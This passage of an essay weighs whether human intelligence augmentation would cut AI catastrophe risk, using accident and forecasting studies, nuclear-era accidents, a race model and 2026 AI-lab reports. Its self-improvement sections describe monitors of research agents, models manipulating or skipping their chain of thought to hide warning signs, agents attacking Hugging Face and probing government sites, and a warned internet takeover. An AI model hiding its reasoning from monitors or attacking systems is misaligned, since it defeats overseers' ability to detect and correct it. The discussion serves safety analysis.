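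Studies of accidental injury measure something closer to the outcome that matters. Sweden used to test nearly all its young men for military service. Whitley and colleagues (2010) linked the IQ scores of 1,109,475 of these men to hospital records covering about two decades. Around 18 per cent of them went into hospital at least once with an accidental injury. After allowing for differences in social background, the researchers found that the risk was about 15 per cent higher for each standard deviation (15 points) lower a man's IQ was. The increase was about 53 per cent for poisoning, 36 per cent for fires and 25 per cent for road accidents, but drowning did not follow this pattern.

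Intelligence does seem to reduce accidents caused by carelessness or poor foresight, which counts against the idea that it is useless against errors of conduct. But part of the link probably reflects how people live. For example, men with lower intelligence test scores more often do dangerous manual work, and statistical adjustment rarely removes the effect of such differences completely.

The effect is also modest. If the Swedish figures held across a gain of 45 points, with each standard deviation cutting the risk by the same factor, the risk of accidental injury would fall by about a third (1.15 cubed is about 1.5) and the risk of a road accident by about half. In the earlier example of the 1,000 designs, false acceptance had to fall a hundredfold before an approved design was 90 per cent likely to be safe. Checking an AI design is very different from driving, so the Swedish figures do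 not show how much augmentation would help there. But people who expect a very large reduction in accidents need a reason to think that intelligence matters far more in research than on the road.

### Forecasting, and training in judgement

Judging a design safe is a forecast, and the best evidence on who forecasts well comes from the Good Judgment Project. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers set it up for a tournament that began in 2011 with funding from the American intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a change of government or an outbreak of fighting. The project graded them with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. The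 score penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, and these would also do the most harm in AI safety.

In 2015 Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 forecasters who had answered questions about 199 events. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated with accuracy at about 0.23. How often people updated their forecasts was a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.49. Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the volunteer forecasters had scored higher than about 70 per cent of the public on intelligence tests, and the very best forecasters higher than about 80 per cent. The best forecasters were clever, but few were near the level that advocates of augmentation have in mind.

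The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to receive less than an hour of training, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained forecasters' in each of the tournament's four years. Putting people in teams also helped. Because the training was assigned at random, we can be fairly confident that it caused the improvement. We can be less confident that the correlation with intelligence is causal, because more intelligent people may also have read more or tried harder.

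In the 2015 analysis, training and teamwork were each linked to accuracy about as strongly as reasoning ability was. But the link with reasoning ability reflects ordinary differences between volunteers, and strong augmentation would be a larger change. If the correlation of 0.23 were causal and held at every level, a gain of 45 IQ points would improve accuracy by about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move an average forecaster past three-quarters of the others. That is probably more than an hour of training achieves, although such training is already available.

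Training can also reduce biases that higher intelligence does not reduce. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game that gave them feedback on their biases, including the bias blind spot and the tendency to look for confirming evidence. The game reduced measured bias by about 32 per cent immediately and by about 24 per cent at least two months later.

In 2019 Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested the same kind of training on a decision much like the approval of a risky design. Business students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a car whose engine had sometimes failed. The exercise was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986, which killed seven astronauts. Students tend to study only the races in which the engine failed, and miss the pattern that appears when they include the successful ones. Those who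 had already done the training were 29 per cent less likely to choose to race, which was the worse option.

The Challenger exercise provides better evidence that training reduces approvals of unsafe designs than anyone has for augmentation. But trainers can warn people only about mistakes that somebody already understands. The exercise has a right answer that can be taught, while an untried AI system may fail in a way that nobody has thought of. Greater intelligence might help most with such failures, but experiments with known answers cannot test this.

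### What went wrong in nuclear weapons work

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group of theoretical physicists to Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller, one of the group, worried that the explosion's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would release more heat and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller later set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946).

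The three physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation, since fusion can spread only if the heating is faster. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so they assumed a rate near the highest that seemed physically possible. Energy losses still exceeded gains, though by a factor of less than two in the least favourable case. They recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

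The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere is the one nuclear case in which people reasoned well about the danger. Able people imagined a catastrophe nobody had seen, found an error in the first calculation, and then chose assumptions that would exaggerate the danger. But the error had raised a false alarm. The atmosphere was never going to ignite, so a less able group that hadn't thought of the danger would also have been safe from it. The episode shows that very intelligent people can analyse an unprecedented risk well, but not that their intelligence prevented an accident.

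On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and thought it would be between 4 and 8. It was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers thought that the lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. In fact a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leave a neutron free to cause further reactions:

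lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

The extra tritium produced more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died within seven months.

The designers erred mainly because they did not know how often the reaction would happen. But they could have known that it was possible. Simple arithmetic with the masses of the nuclei shows that a neutron needs about 2.5 million electronvolts of energy to cause it, and fusion in the bomb produces neutrons with about 14 million. Somebody had to ask how often it would happen and then arrange a measurement. More intelligence might have made someone more likely to ask, but the measurement would still have been necessary. The injuries were also partly due to the commanders' decision to go ahead after forecasters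 had reported less favourable winds the night before.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the Berkeley group made two major thermonuclear calculations in 1942, and got the one about the atmosphere right and the one about lithium wrong. As he says, two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate. But they show that physicists of this calibre could make a basic mistake about fusion in the same period that they ruled out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere.

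With Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, Ord had already worked out what follows for very small risk estimates, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An estimate is only as good as the argument behind it, so the real risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw. Augmentation would help if it made flawed arguments rarer, but it would hardly change the total if it only made people better at calculating the one-in-a-million figure.

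The fatal accidents at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 involved no difficult physics. On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a ball of plutonium with only a guard nearby, although the rules forbade doing such experiments alone. The bricks reflect neutrons back into the metal and bring it closer to a chain reaction. He saw from his instruments that one more brick would be too many, and as he pulled it away he dropped it onto the pile. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium. He was lowering a beryllium shell over it, using the blade of a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

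The criticality accidents that killed Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin at Los Alamos were both errors of conduct. Slotin was one of the laboratory's most experienced people at these experiments. He had sat with Daghlian in hospital, and Enrico Fermi reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he kept working as he did. He did not need to be more intelligent to understand the danger. The laboratory then banned doing the experiments by hand and had operators run them by remote control from a safe distance, which protected everyone regardless of how intelligent or careful they were. Some of the AI incidents of 2026 began with badly configured tests, so they also raise the question of whether greater intelligence would have prevented the error.

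Another episode gives more support to the idea that intelligence prevents serious error. During the war, workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing enriched uranium. Because of secrecy, they didn't know that large amounts of it could start a chain reaction, especially in water. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit. Richard Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and explained the physics, and the engineers changed the plant. Accidents that people prevent leave few records, so a list of famous accidents understates how much scientists helped. Still, the workers had been in danger because they lacked knowledge that others had, and Oppenheimer fixed this by insisting that they be told.

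The mixture of causes limits what augmentation could achieve. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the possibility that alignment work depends heavily on traits with weaker links to IQ, such as patience, humility and the habit of looking for ways a system might fail. If so, the trait that improved least would limit the benefit of improving the others. In a hypothetical example, 40 per cent of serious accidents come from conduct and the rest from bad reasoning or missing knowledge. If augmentation prevented 90 per cent of the second group and none of the first, 46 per cent of the original accidents would still happen. Better reasoning alone could not bring the total below 40 per cent, though the Swedish data suggest that intelligence does improve conduct a little.

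The essay compares such a lopsided change to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength. The child would not do much damage if they also gained an adult's self-control, but otherwise the result would be a disaster.

### Why so few intelligent people work on AI risk

Ignoring a danger can also be an error. Wei Dai argued for augmentation in 2011, but in 2026 he described an observation that had moved him away from it. Assuming his own IQ was 145, he estimated that about 11 million people are more intelligent than he is, and that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are doing nothing about the risk from AI. Ten years earlier, one could have said that they had never thought about AI, but that no longer explains their inaction. Dai concluded that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly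 little to do with intelligence. If so, augmentation would do little to fix humanity's main weakness, and might create more and harder strategic problems.

Another participant thought the figure of 11 million was too high, because test publishers had set the average in rich, healthy countries and the figure applied it to the whole world. Dai had taken the figure from an AI system. He asked for several new estimates, which ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million, and most of them still left him with millions of people to explain.

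The discussion also covered what strategic competence would look like across society after a lot of augmentation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the essay, was still thinking this through, but he guessed that strategic competence is one of a group of rare abilities, along with solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people and organising large groups. Each requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits can achieve much more with a higher IQ, while people who lack them can compensate with intelligence, but only inefficiently and with the help of good ideas from the surrounding culture. He therefore still thought augmentation very valuable, but he also wanted to find out how to improve the other traits, for example through better parenting, and to give augmented children a healthy intellectual environment.

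Dai's observation is weaker evidence about intelligence than it appears, because almost nobody of any intelligence works on AI risk. The relevant comparison is whether intelligent people are more likely to work on it than others. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 people in the world work on AI risk, and that 200 of them are among 7.5 million people with IQs above 145. That is about 27 per million in the high-IQ group, compared with about 0.2 per million among the other 8 billion people. The high-IQ group would be more than a hundred times as likely to work on AI risk, even though almost none of its members do. Part of any real gap would exist because research jobs require ability.

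The same arithmetic supports Dai's practical worry. At 27 per million, 100,000 new people with IQs above 145 would supply about three more people working on AI risk. Benson-Tilsen's reply doesn't remove this problem. If what most people lack is something other than intelligence, augmentation mainly helps the few people who already have it. His hope depends on the right upbringing and culture making such people more common, and he has no more evidence for this than Dai has for his pessimism.

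Choosing what to work on is also different from doing the work carefully. An augmented researcher might never think about extinction and still be very good at finding the flaw in a colleague's safety test. Dai's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the hope that augmented people would see the danger and stop than to the claim that they would make fewer mistakes in the laboratory.

### Beyond the present human range

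None of this evidence comes from strongly augmented people, and almost none comes from people at the top of the existing range of intelligence. The Swedish army graded recruits on a nine-point scale whose highest grade begins at an IQ of about 126, so its data do not distinguish a man with an IQ of 130 from one with an IQ of 170. An online survey with eight or ten puzzles cannot distinguish them either. The nuclear physicists were exceptional, but there were few of them, nobody compared them with a less able group doing the same work, and we know about their accidents mainly because they were famous.

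The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, provides data on people of higher ability. It identified children of about 13 whose test scores put them in the top 1 per cent. Decades later, those in the top quarter of this group had more doctorates and patents on average than those in the bottom quarter. This limited evidence suggests that technical skill keeps rising at the top of the range, so Muehlhauser's doubt about gains above an IQ of 140 does not seem to apply to technical achievement. But patents do not measure how often people wrongly believe that what they have built is safe, and nobody knows whether judgement also keeps improving.

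Evidence from comparing people of different intelligence also may not apply to people whose intelligence is augmented. People with high IQs usually grew up with them, and had years of schooling, friendships and failures in which to learn what their minds were good for. An adult who gained 40 points from a brain implant would have no such experience with their new abilities. We also can't infer from a correlation across the population how a particular method would affect a particular person, since the method might improve speed and memory without improving the habits that usually accompany them.

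The uncertainty does not favour either side. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people so far beyond today's best that they stop fooling themselves, and data from ordinary people cannot rule this out. The link between intelligence and avoiding serious error could be weak between IQs of 90 and 130 but strong at 180. It could also disappear, or people with such minds could share a fault nobody has seen. *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes the argument that, since we do not understand the extremes of human ability, any strong tendency among augmented people would have large effects, and that most large changes are bad.

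Researchers could learn more before anyone is augmented. They could hide serious flaws in some safety arguments for AI systems and ask scientists of widely different measured ability to decide which arguments to approve, after giving half of the scientists an hour of training. Although the results would cover only the ordinary range of ability, they would directly measure how often scientists approve flawed safety arguments, and show whether that rate keeps falling among the most able scientists or levels off.

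## Holding back self-improvement until safety is shown

Suppose a developer has an AI that could do much of the research needed to build its successor, but wants people to stay in charge of that research until someone has shown that the AI is safe. To do this, the developer has to recognise when handing over research becomes dangerous, have a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and be willing to lose time while rivals carry on. Greater intelligence may help a lot with designing the test but very little with accepting the delay.

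### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a measure of how much of its own AI research Claude does. It took internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

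| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3 | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved |

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

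In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work by mid-August. This figure measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) treated it as research output. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

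### Recognising when the danger begins

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent does not show when, if ever, the research became dangerous. A developer could decide to stop before AL5, but people may lose control well before an AI works entirely alone.

Another possible limit is the point at which AI starts choosing the research questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress to a career. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, experienced ones work out how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. OpenAI's researchers also still set the priorities, and high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write.

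However, people who choose all the questions may still be unable to check the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Augmented reviewers might understand difficult transcripts better, but even if each could read 20 times as much, people would see only about 1,000 of the flagged transcripts a week, or 1 per cent.

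Intelligence would help more with deciding what to measure. OpenAI warns that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count but hard to interpret. As agents speed up some parts of the research, the parts they cannot do take up more of people's time and limit the overall pace. A company could therefore automate most of its tasks and see only a modest acceleration, until it automates the last bottleneck and the pace jumps. An able researcher might foresee this jump when a less able one would expect the existing trend to continue.

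But foresight is only useful if the researcher is looking for the danger, and Stanovich's work suggests that intelligence does much less to make people notice that they need to think. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that policymakers specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as running existing models and finding uses for them. People would then do the hard thinking before money had been spent on a particular model and they had a reason to see no danger in it.

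### Having a test of safety

Engineers in some dangerous industries set out their evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Self-improvement makes that context hard to specify. An AI that does research inside a laboratory can cause harm before the company releases anything, and its work produces a new system that the original argument did not cover. The developer therefore needs evidence about training and internal use for each successor as well as for the original system. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

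The repetition makes the standard much harder to meet, as with any series of irreversible decisions. If the risks are independent, a 95 per cent chance that ten models in a row are all safe requires about a 99.5 per cent chance for each.

Meanwhile, one of the main existing tests is becoming less reliable. Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehavior. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that developers can rely on this method less and less. Kahn reports that advanced models can manipulate their chain of thought and sometimes complete complicated tasks without producing one.

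When models learn to hide warning signs, developers accept more of the unsafe ones. If one candidate in ten is safe, a developer might accept 90 per cent of the safe candidates and 1 per cent of the unsafe ones, so an accepted model has about a 91 per cent chance of being safe. If the share of unsafe candidates accepted rises to 10 per cent, that chance falls to 50 per cent. The developer might not notice the change, because a model that hides its faults looks just like one that has none.

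OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement. A developer that promised to wait for a demonstration of safety would therefore be waiting for a method that nobody has yet invented. Augmentation has the most to offer here, because inventing that method requires working out what evidence from one model would show about a more capable one, and exceptional ability tends to matter for theoretical problems of this kind.

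Even so, researchers need sufficiently advanced models to study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that slowing AI development in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, even brilliant theorists would have made little progress in 2023, but researchers of present ability could make a lot now if they had the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that today's models can teach researchers so much, since they don't expect lessons from models people can control to hold for models people can't control.

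Researchers also need computing power. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research to safety work. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12 per cent. A company could double these shares without making anyone more intelligent. Whether it does depends mainly on how much progress it is willing to give up.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

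Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June, Anthropic was calling for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development.

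OpenAI did pause some of its work that summer, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. On 20 July it shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Some other research resumed under stronger controls during this time.

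The company reports that on 7 August it found early evidence that its newest model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. But researchers gave 17.2 per cent more to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2 per cent. So restricting the most dangerous model can leave the research effort almost as large as before. Such a restriction may still improve safety, but a developer that wants to hold back self-improvement also has to restrict the research that leads to better models.

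Anthropic also paused some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

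These pauses show that large AI companies will sometimes give up weeks of work on their most valuable models. But in most cases the companies acted only after their agents had done something alarming. The restriction on Astra is a partial exception, because evidence of the model's capabilities was enough to prompt it. The companies were mostly trying to improve security and monitoring, and did not commit to waiting until somebody had shown that their systems were aligned. By OpenAI's own account, nobody could have shown this for full self-improvement.

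In his September essay, Amodei proposed what he called pacing, something between a short pause and a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would confirm that they had. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to using the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would too.

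Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would help prevent misuse by customers but would not limit self-improvement, which takes place inside the company before anything reaches the public.

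In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". This is the closest proposal yet to a rule against letting AI take over AI research. If governments could enforce such a limit on every developer, no company would fall behind by waiting. The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, had gone further in July, asking the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, it also wanted companies to be open about everything except their models' numerical weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

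### What happens when safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models the pressure not to wait. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

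A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best. In equilibrium the best team wins with a safety level of:

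s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is greater than 1)

To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains from overtaking only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e. The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

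For example, let the two capabilities be 0.7 and 0.5 and let e be 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader tried to be more careful and chose 0.6, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so the rival would do it. Different kinds of augmentation change this example in different ways:

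| Change | Capabilities | Gap | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both teams gain 0.3 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader gains 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Only the second team gains 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Both teams double | 1.4 and 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

In this model, adding the same amount to every team's capability raises all the scores equally, so for any choice of safety levels the same team wins with the same risk. This holds even if the teams don't know one another's capabilities, as long as they know that everyone has made the same gain. Augmentation reduces the danger only if it widens the leader's lead, and increases it if it helps the second team catch up. Anthropic's reported policy since February is similar to the leader's choice in the model, because how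 far the company will hold back depends on how far ahead it is.

Augmentation might widen the gaps even if everyone has it. A team with better equipment and more data might gain more from extra intelligence, as in the last row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues study the effect of a wider spread by drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ. A larger µ also means that ability matters more relative to risk-taking. With two teams and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

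| µ | Teams know nobody's capability, including their own | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk falls as the spread increases, regardless of what the teams know. When every team's capability is public, risk rises with the number of teams. At µ = 2, it rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five.

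More surprisingly, a race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. Publishing figures such as Anthropic's 26 per cent may therefore increase the risk, because rivals can use them to work out how close the race is. But secrecy makes it harder for companies to trust each other, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Companies that agree to slow down need some way to check that the others are keeping to the agreement, and such an agreement could reduce the risk far more than ignorance would. In the two-team example, halving the enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 has the same effect as doubling both capabilities.

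The model assumes that more safety always lowers a team's score, and Amodei disputes that view of competition. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies have become more interested in those practices after candidates turned down their jobs. To the extent that precautions attract good staff, a team can raise s without lowering its score. Amodei calls this a race to the top, though he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to take fewer precautions and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

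The model also leaves out the main benefit people hope for from augmentation, which is that it would make a given level of precaution more effective. In the model, greater capability affects only who wins. Suppose we extend the example so that augmentation halves the chance of disaster at every level of safety for both teams. If the leader kept s at 0.4, the risk would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. But cutting corners is now less dangerous, so the second team will do it to overtake whenever it can. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce s to 0.2, because the rival could then win only with a safety level below zero. This raises the risk to 40 per cent. Augmentation still makes the race safer in this example, but competition cancels a third of the improvement.

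In both versions of the model, the teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. The model therefore shows why able people might recklessly go ahead despite seeing the danger, but not how often people go ahead because they misjudge it.

### Whether more intelligent leaders would stop

Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that more intelligent leaders of AI research would see what they were building and stop. His argument is about people who have failed to see the danger. He believes that anyone who builds a general AI more capable than people will kill everyone, including themselves. He thinks more intelligent leaders would understand how many different goals an AI could end up with and how quickly and deeply it could change itself, and so would realise that they could not reliably monitor it or shut it down. If he is right, augmentation would make people more willing to wait,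 because the delay would seem trivial compared with the danger.

He also argues that augmentation could increase social pressure on AI researchers. They can now dismiss warnings from clever outsiders by saying that the outsiders don't know what the technology is really like. This would be harder if many people were obviously more intelligent than the researchers and knew more about AI, and nearly all of them said it was too dangerous to build. Augmentation might then help even if some augmented people joined AI companies, as long as enough of the others independently concluded that the work was too dangerous.

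Events in 2026 count against the simplest version of this argument, because several leaders now describe the danger themselves and continue AI development. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, but he thought the best argument for training much more intelligent models quickly was the need to build defences, presumably in part against other AI systems. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. In November he still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

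However, someone can acknowledge a serious risk without believing that the project will kill everyone. Amodei gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third. Benson-Tilsen could reply that a more intelligent Amodei would stop believing it, but this assumes the belief is false. Greater intelligence should on average bring people closer to the truth, so if careful developers can make the risk very small, more intelligent leaders would have a better reason to continue. The argument for augmented leaders therefore assumes much of Benson-Tilsen's view of AI risk, and it will not persuade someone who shares Amodei's.

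No increase in Amodei's intelligence would remove his concern about authoritarian states, because the concern is about what other people will do. In the race model, the second team cuts corners because it prefers a risky victory to a rival's success, not because it reasons badly. A more intelligent leader in that position might describe the trap more clearly or think of a better agreement to escape it. Augmentation could help people find better ways to verify such agreements, since countries will be reluctant to slow down if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same.

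AI company leaders also have a financial reason to believe that a moderate slowdown will be enough, because they have so much to lose from a long halt. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible sale of shares, and that xAI had raised 20 billion dollars to expand. Stanovich found that intelligence gives little protection against bias on this kind of question. This doesn't mean Amodei is wrong, and a real slowdown would cost his company money too. But we cannot assume that a more intelligent person in his job would judge the matter more neutrally.

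The social pressure Benson-Tilsen hopes for has partly arrived without augmentation. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support for Amodei's September essay. Resistance came mainly from governments. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Neither man runs an AI laboratory, and augmented researchers would have to persuade both of them, or their successors, before a speed limit could bind every developer.

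## Relying on a question-answering AI

A developer that cannot yet make self-improvement safe might instead build an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. An oracle does no harm until somebody reads an answer and acts on it, so the reader is the main safeguard. The reader can fail by not noticing that an answer is wrong, by being persuaded to act against their own interest, or by asking a question whose correct answer is harmful to act on. A more intelligent reader should do better in each case, but how much better depends largely on whether anyone can check the answer without relying on the reader's judgement.

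### Wrong answers in mathematics

Mathematicians have unusually good protection against wrong answers. A proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and checking one takes much less work than finding it. If there are ten options at each of 20 steps, someone looking for the proof has 100 billion billion sequences to search, while someone checking it has only 20 steps to examine. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the two numbers had taken him "three years of Sundays", but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon.

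A computer can check a proof if somebody first translates it into a programming language such as Lean. The reader then doesn't have to trust the proof's author or be as capable.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by a model it had not released, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

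OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has yet verified in Lean.

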